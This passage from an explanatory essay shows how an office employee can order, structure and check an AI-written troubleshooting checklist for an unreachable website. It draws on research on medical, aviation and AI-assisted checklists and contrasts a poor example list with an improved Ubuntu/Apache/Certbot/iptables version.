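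The dry run that tests the certificate now counts as 22 minutes, so its ratio falls from 0.15 to about 0.014. That is below the firewall's 0.025, so the dry run moves from second place to last. The list then averages the equivalent of 23.6 minutes, compared with 28.6 if the dry run had stayed second. It makes more sense, though, to replace the dry run with reading the expiry date, which shows whether the certificate has expired, avoids the risk, and brings the average back to 12.6 minutes.

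The cost of a repair doesn't affect the order in the same way. In Breese and Heckerman's formula, the person repairs a part only after finding that it is faulty, so each repair adds the same amount to the average cost wherever its test stands in the list. This is a good reason to keep tests and repairs separate. With an item such as "restart the web service and see if that helps", she takes on the cost and risks of a repair before she knows that she needs it.

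### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes there is exactly one fault. Breese and Heckerman think this is usually reasonable, because two parts of a device are unlikely to fail at the same time. It is less reasonable after an update, which can change many things at once. The employee should therefore reload the home page after each repair and continue down the list if it still fails. Heckerman and colleagues allow for several faults by recalculating the probabilities after every step, although the resulting order is only approximately the best.

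The time a test takes can also depend on what was done before it. If logging in to the server takes five minutes, a one-minute test there takes six, but a two-minute test run straight afterwards takes only two. It may then be quicker to run both while she is logged in, even if something else has a slightly better ratio. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (2012) covers groups of actions like these, which share the work of opening and closing the group.

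The simple version also requires tests that give clear and correct results. A status command with the wrong service name, for example, returns an error that she could misread. If she then crosses off the actual cause, she won't find the fault by working through the rest of the list.

Finally, the true cause has to be on the list. If the employee could be sure it was, she wouldn't need the third test, because once she had ruled out the service and the certificate, only the firewall would remain. She could start changing its rules without having seen evidence that they were at fault. The third test is worth 20 minutes only because the list may be incomplete.

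### When the right answer is missing

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) show what can happen when a checklist is incomplete. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, they gave 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with shortness of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests, such as an X-ray or a heart tracing, before making a diagnosis.

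One group only had to give a final diagnosis. A second also had to write down and rank the diagnoses they considered. The remaining students did the same with a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses in alphabetical order. This list included the correct diagnosis for only three of each student's six patients. The researchers used two versions of the list, so that each patient's diagnosis was on it for only some students.

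| | Correct diagnoses | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59.1 | 2 min 59 s |
| Own written list only | 53% | 65.5 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 72.8 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without it | 43% | 68.3 | 4 min 20 s |

Students did far better when the right diagnosis was on the list. When it was missing, they did slightly worse than students with no list, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't clear that an incomplete list harmed accuracy. Adjusted for case difficulty, their accuracy was an estimated three percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 points lower to nine points higher.

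On the averages alone, even a rather poor list is worth having. If a list contains the right answer with probability x, students with the list reach the same accuracy as students without one when

0.75x + 0.43(1 − x) = 0.49

which gives an x of about 0.19. A list that includes the true cause in more than about one case in five would improve accuracy overall. That is a low standard for an AI-written list of common website faults, though these were students with clear-cut cases, not an office employee with a server.

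More worryingly, both kinds of list made students significantly more confident than students without one, including when the right diagnosis was missing from the list. The lists also didn't lead them to order more tests, or more relevant ones. An employee with an incomplete list may similarly feel close to the answer when she isn't.

Kämmer and colleagues told the students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list and that they should add their own ideas. That warning evidently didn't make up for the missing diagnosis. A line such as "other causes are possible" at the bottom of an AI-written list will probably do no better. It would be more useful to make "none of these" a separate item that states which results lead to it and what to do next. The experiment didn't test such an item, so this is an inference from its results, but adding the item takes almost no effort.

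### When to stop

Aviation checklists show why the last item needs an instruction for when the problem remains. Barbara Burian, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies or accidents, observed a similar number of pilots in simulators, and analysed emergency checklists from more than 30 aircraft manufacturers and airlines. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, she reports that crews quite often complete a checklist and still have the problem. Only a few of the checklists she analysed included guidance for this.

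In 2000, the crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 had trouble with the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. They completed every relevant checklist, then kept troubleshooting. This seems to have made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed into the Pacific. Burian recommends that checklists tell crews what to do when the steps don't work and what not to try.

The employee can use a rule from Heckerman and colleagues' report to decide roughly when to stop. In their method, the user can call for service that has a fixed cost and is certain to repair the fault. The user should call when 1 divided by that cost is greater than the ratio for every remaining test.

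Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true cause isn't on the employee's list, and she scales down the other probabilities to match. The service then has a probability of 0.16, the certificate 0.24 and the firewall 0.40. Once she rules out the service and the certificate, the probability is two thirds for the firewall and one third for an unlisted cause.

Suppose calling her colleague is equivalent to spending h minutes of her own time. Testing the firewall first then takes the equivalent of 20 + h/3 minutes on average, because she will still have to call him in one case in three. Calling him straight away takes the equivalent of h minutes. The two are equal at h = 30, so she should call him before reading any firewall rules if the call is equivalent to less than half an hour of her time. If he charges for half a day, she should read the rules first.

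She will rarely know these numbers well enough to calculate, but she can still set a limit before she starts, such as 30 minutes or the end of the list. After an hour of work, it is easy to believe the next attempt will succeed.

### A list of causes or one recommended answer

An assistant could also recommend an answer instead of giving a list. If it recommends the most likely cause, the employee starts with the 20-minute test. A short list at least shows her the two quick tests.

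Evidence on which form of help leads to better decisions comes from Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a dissertation at the University of Munich. Zhang and his colleagues studied diversions, when pilots have to land somewhere other than planned because of, say, a medical emergency or a technical failure. They built four versions of a tool for choosing an airport:

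- The baseline showed the surrounding airports and their data in a table, without AI.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports and recommended the best ones once an emergency occurred.
- The hint version pointed out possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, such as a storm on the route, but recommended none of them.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

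Thirty-two professional pilots each used one version in three simulated flights. In the third flight, the AI rated Hanover as the best airport but did not account for the heavy traffic there, which made Hanover a poor choice. Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendation version than with the baseline. Pilots with the hint or combined version were more likely to avoid Hanover than those with recommendations alone, but less likely than those with no AI.

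So the hints were safer than a bare recommendation, but they still seem to have led some pilots to the wrong airport. This matters for a troubleshooting checklist, which also directs attention to some things and away from others. The Hanover result comes from a single flight, and if Zhang divided the pilots equally, only eight used each version. He chose that flight because the AI would be wrong, so the result can't show which version is best when the AI is mostly right.

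Some of the results favour recommendations. Pilots with the combined version made faster decisions in the second flight. They used the hints to prepare a plan, which the recommendation then confirmed. A recommendation alone saved no time compared with hints, because pilots had to work out whether it was right. Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful near the end of a decision, after people have done some thinking of their own. All the pilots liked the hints, but they disagreed about the recommendations, which some thought would leave them less involved in the decision.

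Another experiment in the dissertation suggests that a recommended answer is least suitable for someone in the employee's position. Two hundred people read short biographies and guessed each subject's profession with the help of an AI's suggestions. They relied on the AI less appropriately when the decision was difficult. Explanations helped them reject wrong suggestions in easy cases, but became less effective as the cases got harder. An experienced administrator might find "it's probably the firewall" useful as a second opinion, but the employee has no opinion of their own to compare it with.

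A list can also show how likely each cause is. Tappan (2010) developed GUIDER, a checklist for people who supervise unmanned vehicles, in the MIT master's thesis *Designing an error resolution checklist for a shared manned-unmanned environment*. An ordinary error checklist is designed for operators who can quickly identify the error and then follow the steps for it. GUIDER instead displayed the likelihood of different errors, to help operators whose sensor data was unreliable.

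Thirty-six people each used either GUIDER or a traditional checklist in three simulated scenarios, with low, medium and high sensor reliability. GUIDER users resolved errors better when the information was uncertain, but the two groups did equally well when it was highly certain. Tappan calls for tests in more realistic settings, and GUIDER's likelihoods are not necessarily comparable with a language model's guesses. Still, the result applies well to the office. One recommended step is enough if the server has printed "certificate expired", but an employee who has only "not answering" to go on benefits from seeing several causes.

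She can have both by asking for the list first and a recommendation later, when she has test results to give the assistant. The recommendation is then based on more evidence, and she has something to compare it with.

### What each item needs

A useful item tells the employee how to run the test, what she should see, what each result means, whether the step changes anything, and how to undo it. "Check the certificate" contains none of this. On a server that uses Certbot, a complete version might look like this:

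| Part | Certificate item |
|---|---|
| Test | Run `sudo certbot certificates` |
| Expected result | The word "VALID" and a number of days |
| Other results | "EXPIRED": this is probably the cause. No certificates found: another program may manage them, so the test settles nothing |
| Changes | No settings |
| Undo | Nothing to undo |

The most common omission is probably a description of an inconclusive result. Many lists allow only a "yes" or "no" for each test, so a mistyped command or a missing file looks like a "no". The employee can't be expected to recognize an inconclusive result unless the item describes it.

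One result can also have several explanations. Burian describes crews who see a low oil pressure warning and start the checklist for it, when the pressure is low because the engine has stopped and they need the engine failure checklist. She suggests that checklists direct crews to other signs that distinguish similar problems. For the office, "the page doesn't load on the phone" needs a second test, such as opening another site, in case the phone has lost its connection.

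The list should start with its purpose. In *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2014), Burian describes the "condition statement", a short description of the problem under a checklist's title, which pilots use to check that they have the right checklist. On an AI-written list, a first line such as "for a site that loads slowly" would show the employee at once that the assistant had misunderstood her.

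A checklist can also be too long to finish. Burian cites a 12-page checklist for an electrical failure. Investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists on Swissair Flight 111 could have taken 30 minutes or more, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew noticed an unusual smell. The stakes are lower for the employee, but she may well give up halfway through a long list. Putting the expected time beside each item helps her decide whether to start it.

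Stress makes even simple arithmetic difficult. Burian reports that crews in simulators had trouble multiplying landing distances by factors such as 1.725, and that instructors sometimes told them just to double the distance. It is better to have the employee look for the word "EXPIRED" than compare two dates in different time zones.

People also make mistakes when working through a good list. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) lists 15 types of error that pilots make with paper checklists. Several could easily happen in an office, and the wording or layout of a list can make them less likely.

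| Error in the cockpit | Same error in the office | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an item or losing the place | She answers the phone and misses the certificate test | Number the items and leave space for each result |
| Following the wrong branch | She renews a certificate that is still valid | Name the next step beside each result |
| Wrongly confirming an item | She reads "could not be found" as "stopped" | Quote the words that she should see |
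| Forgetting a step for later | She never tests the firewall rule after a restart | Put the later test in a calendar |

Boorman worked for Boeing, whose electronic checklist deals with many of these errors automatically. He and a colleague estimated, for each of 81 accidents, the chance that an electronic checklist would have prevented it. The chances added up to 15.2 accidents for the version on the Boeing 777, which senses the position of many switches and selects the right checklist for a warning. The total was 8.3 for a simpler version that isn't connected to the switches and warnings. Boorman concedes that he and his colleague were not impartial, and nobody has tested their estimates experimentally. An assistant's list does even less than the simpler version, since it can't keep the employee's place or stop her from skipping an item.

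### How models divide up a problem

A list can contain only true statements and still divide up the problem badly. The model may leave out a cause, combine two questions in one item, split one question into several, or add items that have nothing to do with the fault. A combined item allows only one answer to two questions, so if the employee ticks "check that the service is running and the certificate is valid", she may have checked only the service. Split items make a list look thorough without adding information.

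Evidence that the division matters comes from the use of checklists in AI training. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned instructions into lists of yes-or-no requirements, and another model graded answers against them. Training an AI system with these grades improved its score on a test of following instructions by up to 11.1 percentage points, but the gain depended on the quality of the checklists. *Soft-SVeRL* also argues that a longer checklist can't make up for a poor division into items. The study covered grading, not fault-finding, but it would be surprising if badly divided lists worked better for a person.

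### A poor list and a better one

Here is an invented but plausible reply to the employee's description of the fault:

1. Check that the server is configured correctly.
2. Make sure that Apache is running, and restart it if necessary: `systemctl restart httpd`.
3. Check when the certificate became valid.
4. Check when the certificate expires.
5. Run `certbot renew --dry-run`.
6. Compress large images so that pages load faster.
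7. Switch off the firewall and see whether the site comes back.
8. If the problem persists, reinstall Apache.

The list is a poor guide, even though every item sounds reasonable. The first item has no test. The second combines a test with a repair, gives a command only for the repair, and uses the wrong service name for Ubuntu. Items 3 and 4 split one question in two, and item 5 may restart the web service. Compressing images might help a slow site, but not one that has stopped responding. Item 7 exposes the server and includes no step for turning the firewall back on. The last item should be an instruction to stop, but it is the most disruptive change on the list.

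The rewritten version starts with a condition statement: *Use this list if customers can't load the home page after an update. It is for an Ubuntu server with Apache, Certbot and iptables. Steps 1 to 4 change no settings. Write down every result. If you see a result that isn't listed, or 30 minutes have passed, go to step 5.*

| Step | Do this | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where it fails (1 minute) | Load the home page on an office computer. Switch off Wi-Fi on a phone, check that another site opens, then load the home page there. | Certificate warning: go to 3. Loads only in the office: go to 4. Loads nowhere: go to 2. Loads on both: change nothing, and ask the customer what they see. |
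| 2. Web service (1 minute) | On the server, run `systemctl status apache2`. | "active (running)", as expected: go to 3. "failed" or "inactive": repair A. "could not be found": the name may be wrong and the test settles nothing, so go to 5. |
| 3. Certificate (2 minutes) | Run `sudo certbot certificates`. | "VALID", as expected: go to 4, or to 5 if the browser gave a warning, because Apache may still be using an old copy. "EXPIRED": repair B. None found: go to 5. |
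| 4. Firewall (20 minutes) | Run `sudo iptables -S`. Look for a rule with `--dport 443` and `-j ACCEPT`. | Above the rule that rejects everything else, as expected: go to 5. Below it or missing: repair C. |
| 5. None of these | Stop. Don't restart, reinstall or switch off anything else. | Send all the results to the colleague who looks after servers. |

The repairs come after the tests, so that she reaches one only when a result has pointed to it:

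| Repair | Do this | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Service | Run `sudo apachectl configtest`. If it prints "Syntax OK", run `sudo systemctl start apache2`. If not, go to 5. | Starts the web service | `sudo systemctl stop apache2` |
| B. Certificate | Run `sudo certbot renew`. | Replaces the expired certificate and may restart the web service | No useful way back, since the old certificate has expired |
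| C. Firewall | Ask the colleague whether he closed port 443 on purpose. If not, save the rules, add the new one above the final rule, and apply them with a two-minute rollback. | Lets anyone reach the website | Let the two minutes run out, or load the saved rules |

After any repair, she repeats step 1. If she has changed the firewall, she also repeats it after the next restart, because the restart may have removed the new rule.

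The new list is much longer than the old one, but she will usually need only a small part of it. If the service has stopped, she runs two tests in two minutes and goes straight to repair A. If the firewall is at fault, she skips steps 2 and 3. The order of steps 2 to 4 matters only when the first result doesn't point clearly to one cause, and she then takes them in order of their ratios of probability to time.

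An assistant can produce this format if she asks for it, but it can also fill in the boxes wrongly, for example by writing "changes nothing" beside a dry run. Even then, she has a specific claim about side effects to check in Certbot's documentation, which the poor list didn't give her.

Burian recommends having a checklist tested by pilots of varying experience who had no part in writing it. In the office, the colleague can read the list for mistakes, and the employee can run steps 1 to 4 on a day when the website is working. She will then know what the normal results look like, and a wrong service name will show up before it can mislead her. She should also keep a printed copy, because she may not be able to open a list stored on the server when she needs it.
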